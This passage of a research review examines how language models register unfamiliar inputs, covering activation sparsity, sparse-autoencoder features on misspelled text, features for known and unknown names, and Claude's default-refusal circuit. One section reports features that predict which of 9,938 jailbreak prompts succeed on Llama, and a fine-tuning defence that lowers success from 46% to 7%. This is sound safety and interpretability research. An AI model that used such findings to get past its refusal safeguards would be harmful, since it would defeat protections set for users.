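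The published figures only partly support this. New facts produced slightly sparser activity than memorized ones in the largest network, but not consistently in the smaller ones. If only the activity on familiar inputs became denser, the gap should also have widened during the second phase. Instead, activity spread out about equally on both between steps 1,500 and 2,500, with Top-10% Energy falling from 46.44% to 45.67% on memorized facts and from 47.04% to 46.22% on the hardest new ones.

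The study also includes a mathematical model in which weight decay, a penalty that shrinks a network's weights during training, causes the first phase. But Jin and colleagues trained their small transformers without weight decay, so something else must have caused the first phase in those models.

The hardest new facts also differ from the others in that they follow from short rules, and several answers often fit the same question. Sparser activity might therefore reflect uncertainty about which answer to give rather than unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues drew the same distinction between unusual inputs and uncertain labels for image classifiers.

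### More active features on corrupted text

Suresh and colleagues found an apparently opposite result. They trained a 25-million-parameter GPT-2 model on TinyStories, a collection of simple GPT-4-written stories that they expected to contain no typos. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's residual stream. These autoencoders penalize total activity rather than fixing the number of active features, so that number can vary with the input.

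The researchers added typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters with ones from nearby keys or changing capitals, then counted how many different features became active anywhere in the text. With a typo in every word, the count in layer 6 of 8 was nearly 30% higher than on clean text. Extra tokens can't explain the increase, because the model reads one character at a time and the typos didn't change the length of the text.

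The count can rise without more features being active at once. Suppose each of 100 tokens activates 10 features. If all the tokens activate the same 10, the count is 10. If half of them activate a different 10, the count is 20.

The pattern also appeared in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 66.7% to 51.0% with typos in 5% of the words. On MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions from the training data, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3% with typos in 75% of the words, while the number of active features rose by up to 10.2%. Some of the larger drop on MMLU may therefore come from typos interfering with memorized questions. Llama also processes pieces of words instead of characters, so a misspelled word can split into more tokens, which alone could raise the number of active features.

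To turn these observations into a detector, Suresh and colleagues add the reconstruction error to a measure of how unusual the active features are:

`error / s + Σ_i h_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i)`

Here s is the median error on training text, h_i is the activation of feature i, and p_i is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. A feature with an activation of 2 adds 9.2 to the score if it is active on 1% of training examples, and nothing if it is active on half of them. They call the result an energy score, though it has nothing to do with the energy score for logits. On the small model, the AUROCs were:

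| Detector | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Features and reconstruction error | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.2% | 98.2% |
| Entropy | 57.3% | 78.4% |

The score responds to more than spelling. It averaged 528 on the stories, 569 when half the words had typos, and 600 on Shakespeare. But the comparison with other detectors uses only the sum, so it doesn't show whether the reconstruction error or the unusual features contributed more to the score's performance.

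### Whether the extra features are spurious

Suresh and colleagues describe the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers from the corrupted text, but the autoencoder could also have introduced them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested autoencoders on new combinations of known concepts, using artificial data whose correct features were known. Even autoencoders trained with the correct answers failed to recover the features of an unseen combination. Sparse coding, which searches for the best set of features separately for each input, recovered them. Applying sparse coding to the misspelled stories would help show whether the extra features come from the model or from the autoencoder.

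The evidence on jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, is harder to interpret. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 9,938 of them, and 46% succeeded. They picked the 100 features most correlated with success and measured them at the last token of the prompt. On average, 10.2 of these features were active on successful prompts and 5.3 on unsuccessful ones. Some difference is inevitable, because they chose the features for their correlation with success. The total number of active features was also higher on successful prompts, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that choice.

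But both groups consist of jailbreak attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that either is less familiar than an ordinary request. The features active at the last token may also partly reflect the answer the model is about to generate. A long story or a set of instructions could require more features than a short refusal, even if the prompts that led to them were equally familiar.

Suresh and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama to move its features on successful jailbreak prompts towards their average on unsuccessful ones. On new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, and MMLU accuracy dropped by only 0.09%. This shows that the features, or something that changes with them, affect whether the model complies. It doesn't show that they represent unfamiliarity, because making activations resemble those that precede a refusal should produce more refusals whether or not they do.

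### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result:

| | Jin and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Less familiar inputs | harder tasks | misspelled text and successful jailbreaks |
| Measure | concentration of activity in neurons | number of active sparse features |
| Layer | last | 6 of 8, or 19 of 32 |
| Position | last token | whole text for typos, last token for jailbreaks |

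The measures alone are enough to remove the apparent contradiction, because a feature is a direction that can involve many neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons. Feature A has the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and feature B has (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5):

| Active features | Neurons | Share of energy in the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| A at 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 50% |
| A at 2 and B at 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 100% |

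Adding a feature can make the neurons' activity sparser or denser, depending on the features' directions. Here it makes the activity sparser, because the two features cancel in half of the neurons.

The choice of layer may also matter. In layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, harder problems produced slightly denser activity, the opposite of the pattern in the last layer. This would be consistent with the model activating more features in its inner layers and ending with a more concentrated output, but the correlation is too weak to be strong evidence.

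A direct test would run one model on easy and hard problems, each with and without typos, with the number of tokens matched. It would measure Top-10% Energy, the number of active features and the reconstruction error at every layer for the same token. If typos left the last hidden state as dense as before, that would count against Jin and colleagues' general claim that a larger shift produces sparser activity. If hard problems activated no more features than easy ones, the extra features would be a response to corrupted text rather than difficulty. For now, the two results are compatible, and neither identifies a particular neuron or feature that responds to unfamiliarity.

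### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a feature in two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They recorded the sparse features at the last token of each name and calculated a separation score:

`share of unknown names that activate the feature − share of known names that activate it`

A feature active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 65 points. Some feature will always separate known from unknown athletes by chance, or because it responds to a kind of name. The researchers therefore scored each feature separately on athletes, films, songs and cities, and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

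The best features came from the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan", and on "20 Angry Men" but not on "12 Angry Men". Another did the reverse. Ferrando and colleagues found similar pairs in Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were more active on these songs, and the features for known names were less active.

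To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the residual stream x:

`x_new = x + α · d`

They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% for every kind of name, while adding the "known" direction lowered them slightly. In one example, the model normally declined to answer a question about an invented athlete, Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when they added the "known" direction. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

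The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Ferrando and colleagues compared them with ten random features added at the same strength, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

They also found a mechanism that likely explains part of the effect. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, retrieve facts from a name, and these heads paid less attention to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction to a known name also reduced their attention to that name, which makes the model less able to recall facts it has learned.

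### Recognizing a name without refusing

A model's activations can indicate that a name is unfamiliar even when the model still answers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, and measured how dispersed their activations were at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), extends the tests to twelve models from four families and reports that these measures separated well-known from invented names with an AUROC of 95–100%.

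Only two of 2,520 answers about athletes were refusals and one was hedged, although 42 of the athletes do not exist. With the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B refused every time it was asked about 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 real but obscure ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones, so the wording of the questions alone doesn't explain the lack of refusals.

The Bielik signal was also much worse at separating obscure real names from invented ones, with an AUROC of 65–82%. This makes sense if the signal measures what the model has learned, since both kinds of name are unfamiliar to it. The signal is also much worse at predicting whether the model will answer correctly about a familiar name.

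Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that predict wrong answers. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73.2%. On ordinary text, it activated on statements such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The feature thus represents missing information as a topic, which is common in the training text. Image classifiers have no equivalent, because none of their training labels means "unknown".

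### Refusal as the default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what determines whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. They used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to follow how features influence one another. One question asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and a group of "can't answer" features led it to apologize and decline.

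Features that respond to almost any question from a user activate this group, so the model declines by default. A general feature for first names likewise helps activate features for unknown names. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "basketball".

Interventions supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them on the question about Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

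The signal of unfamiliarity can also fail when a name is familiar but the answer isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he did not write. Features for known people were weakly active. Strongly suppressing them increased the activity of the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and eventually made the model refuse to answer.

### What this means for the Familiarity Hypothesis

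These features in Gemma and Claude become active when an input is unfamiliar. This counts against the strongest version of the view that networks register only missing familiarity, which holds that nothing becomes active to indicate novelty. But the Karpathy experiment suggests that the features respond to the loss of familiar features. The "unknown name" features became more active although the name in the question stayed the same, so they cannot have been responding to a new pattern in the input.

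A network can produce such a signal in the same way as the absence features that Dietterich and Guyer found in image classifiers:

`can't answer = ReLU(3 − known answer)`

The result is 3 when "known answer" is 0, and 0 when "known answer" is 5. The "can't answer" features are therefore compatible with the Familiarity Hypothesis.

Differences in training limit the comparison between language models and image classifiers. Dietterich and Guyer's explanation starts from the fact that image classifiers are trained without novel classes, whereas developers train chat models to decline some questions. Ferrando and colleagues found the "unknown" features with autoencoders trained on the original Gemma models, which had not yet had this training, so the later training probably used a signal that already existed. But even the original models had been trained on a lot of text about things that nobody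 knows. An ImageNet classifier has had neither kind of training and may have no such features.

Single-neuron evidence is stronger for familiarity than for unfamiliarity. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven models from five families for neurons that respond to one particular person or thing, and found candidates in the early layers of all of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying one such neuron's activation by a negative number made the model much worse at recalling facts about the neuron's subject, but it could still write fluently and recall facts about other subjects. Activating the neuron on a placeholder word could restore access to the facts. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other models.

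A sharper test would combine this intervention with Ferrando and colleagues' measurements. A researcher could silence the neuron for a familiar person and record the "unknown" feature on that person's name. If the feature became active, it would be detecting the absence of a familiar response. If it stayed inactive while the model lost the facts, it would more likely depend on the name itself, such as an unusual spelling.
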